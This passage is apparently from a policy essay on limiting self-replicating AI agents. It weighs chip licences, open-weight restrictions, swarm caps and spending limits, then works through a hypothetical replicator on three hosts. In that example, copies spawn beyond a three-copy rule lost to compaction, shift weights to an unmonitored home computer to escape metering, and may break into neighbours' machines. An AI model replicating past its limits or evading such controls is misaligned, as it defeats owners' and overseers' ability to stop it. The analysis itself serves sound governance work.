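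Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among institutions. For example, one body could issue chip licences, and a court could hear appeals from owners who were refused renewal. Appeals would protect owners from mistakes and abuse, but a replicator could keep spreading if a refusal took effect only after the court ruled. The refusal could instead take effect immediately, and the court could reverse it later.

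Open-weight models are a separate point of disagreement. Novosti reports that Hayum wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit their release. Ball doesn't think a ban would solve the problem, and he finds it plausible that people should want more open models for self-defense.

Restricting releases wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded, including Qwen and GLM-5.2, but it could delay a replicator's access to more capable ones. It would also make defensive research harder, since both Palisade and Anthropic used open-weight models to study replication. The case for restricting a release is strongest when the new model would make replication much easier than existing models do.

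Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, also proposes restricting the number of agents directly. He would outlaw large swarms because he thinks people can supervise only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten agents. A cloud company could enforce a limit of ten agents per account. For someone with their own hardware, the law would be only a norm unless officials monitored that hardware. The law could also prevent harmless uses, such as hospital administration, which CBS News gives as an example of a swarm's work.

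The two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal claim no special expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers on environmental risks. They expect the necessary measures to be less sweeping than the debate suggests. Expiring logins, spending caps and better default passwords are measures of this kind. They wouldn't stop every replicator, but they would make spreading harder without requiring anyone to monitor home computers.

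Some replicators may get past all of these limits. According to Digi24's Romanian account, *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, Hayum's report also urges the United States to prepare in case prevention fails and to limit what sovereign agents could then do.

### One replicator on three hosts

Consider a hypothetical replicator that carries a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model. Its maker has trained the model not to break into other people's machines and has written "Never run more than three copies in total" in its instruction file. It has three copies:

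- One runs on a prepaid cloud account with 1,000 credits, where each copy costs 10 credits a day.
- Another runs on a cluster of eight chips that need a new licence every hour. No current law requires such licences.
- The last runs on a gaming computer that a volunteer set up at home and then forgot.

| Limit | Cloud account | Licensed cluster | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | At most 100 copy-days | Whatever the cluster's owner will pay | None for the copy; the volunteer pays for electricity |
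| Hardware | Whatever the account can rent | Eight chips, with an hourly licence | Enough memory for one copy |
| Who can stop it | The cloud company | The owner or the licence issuer | The volunteer; the internet provider can cut the connection |
| Instruction file | Only if the harness loads it and the model follows it | The same | The same |
| Trained values | Present, but may fail | The same | The same |

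Suppose compaction removes the three-copy rule from each copy's context, and each has a job it could finish sooner with help. The cloud copy can start 99 more, if the company allows that many, but 100 copies would use up the balance in a day. The copy on the cluster can fill the eight chips with child copies. The issuer can stop them all within an hour by refusing to renew the licence, but only after somebody notices them.

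A program on a home computer with no room for a second copy needs another machine to replicate. If it rents one, it has to pay. Its trained values or the neighbour's password may stop it from breaking into a neighbour's computer, but no meter or chip licence applies to the attempt.

Suppose the maker had used further training to remove the model's reluctance to break into computers. The balance on the cloud account and the licence on the cluster would work exactly as before. The home copy would be much more dangerous, because the neighbour's computer would have only its own defences.

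The copies can also move between hosts. Before its balance runs out, the cloud copy could send its weights to a home computer that somebody had offered it. The cloud company could prevent this by blocking large outgoing transfers from the account. Otherwise, the company would charge for the transfer, but its metering would have no effect on the copy running on the home computer.
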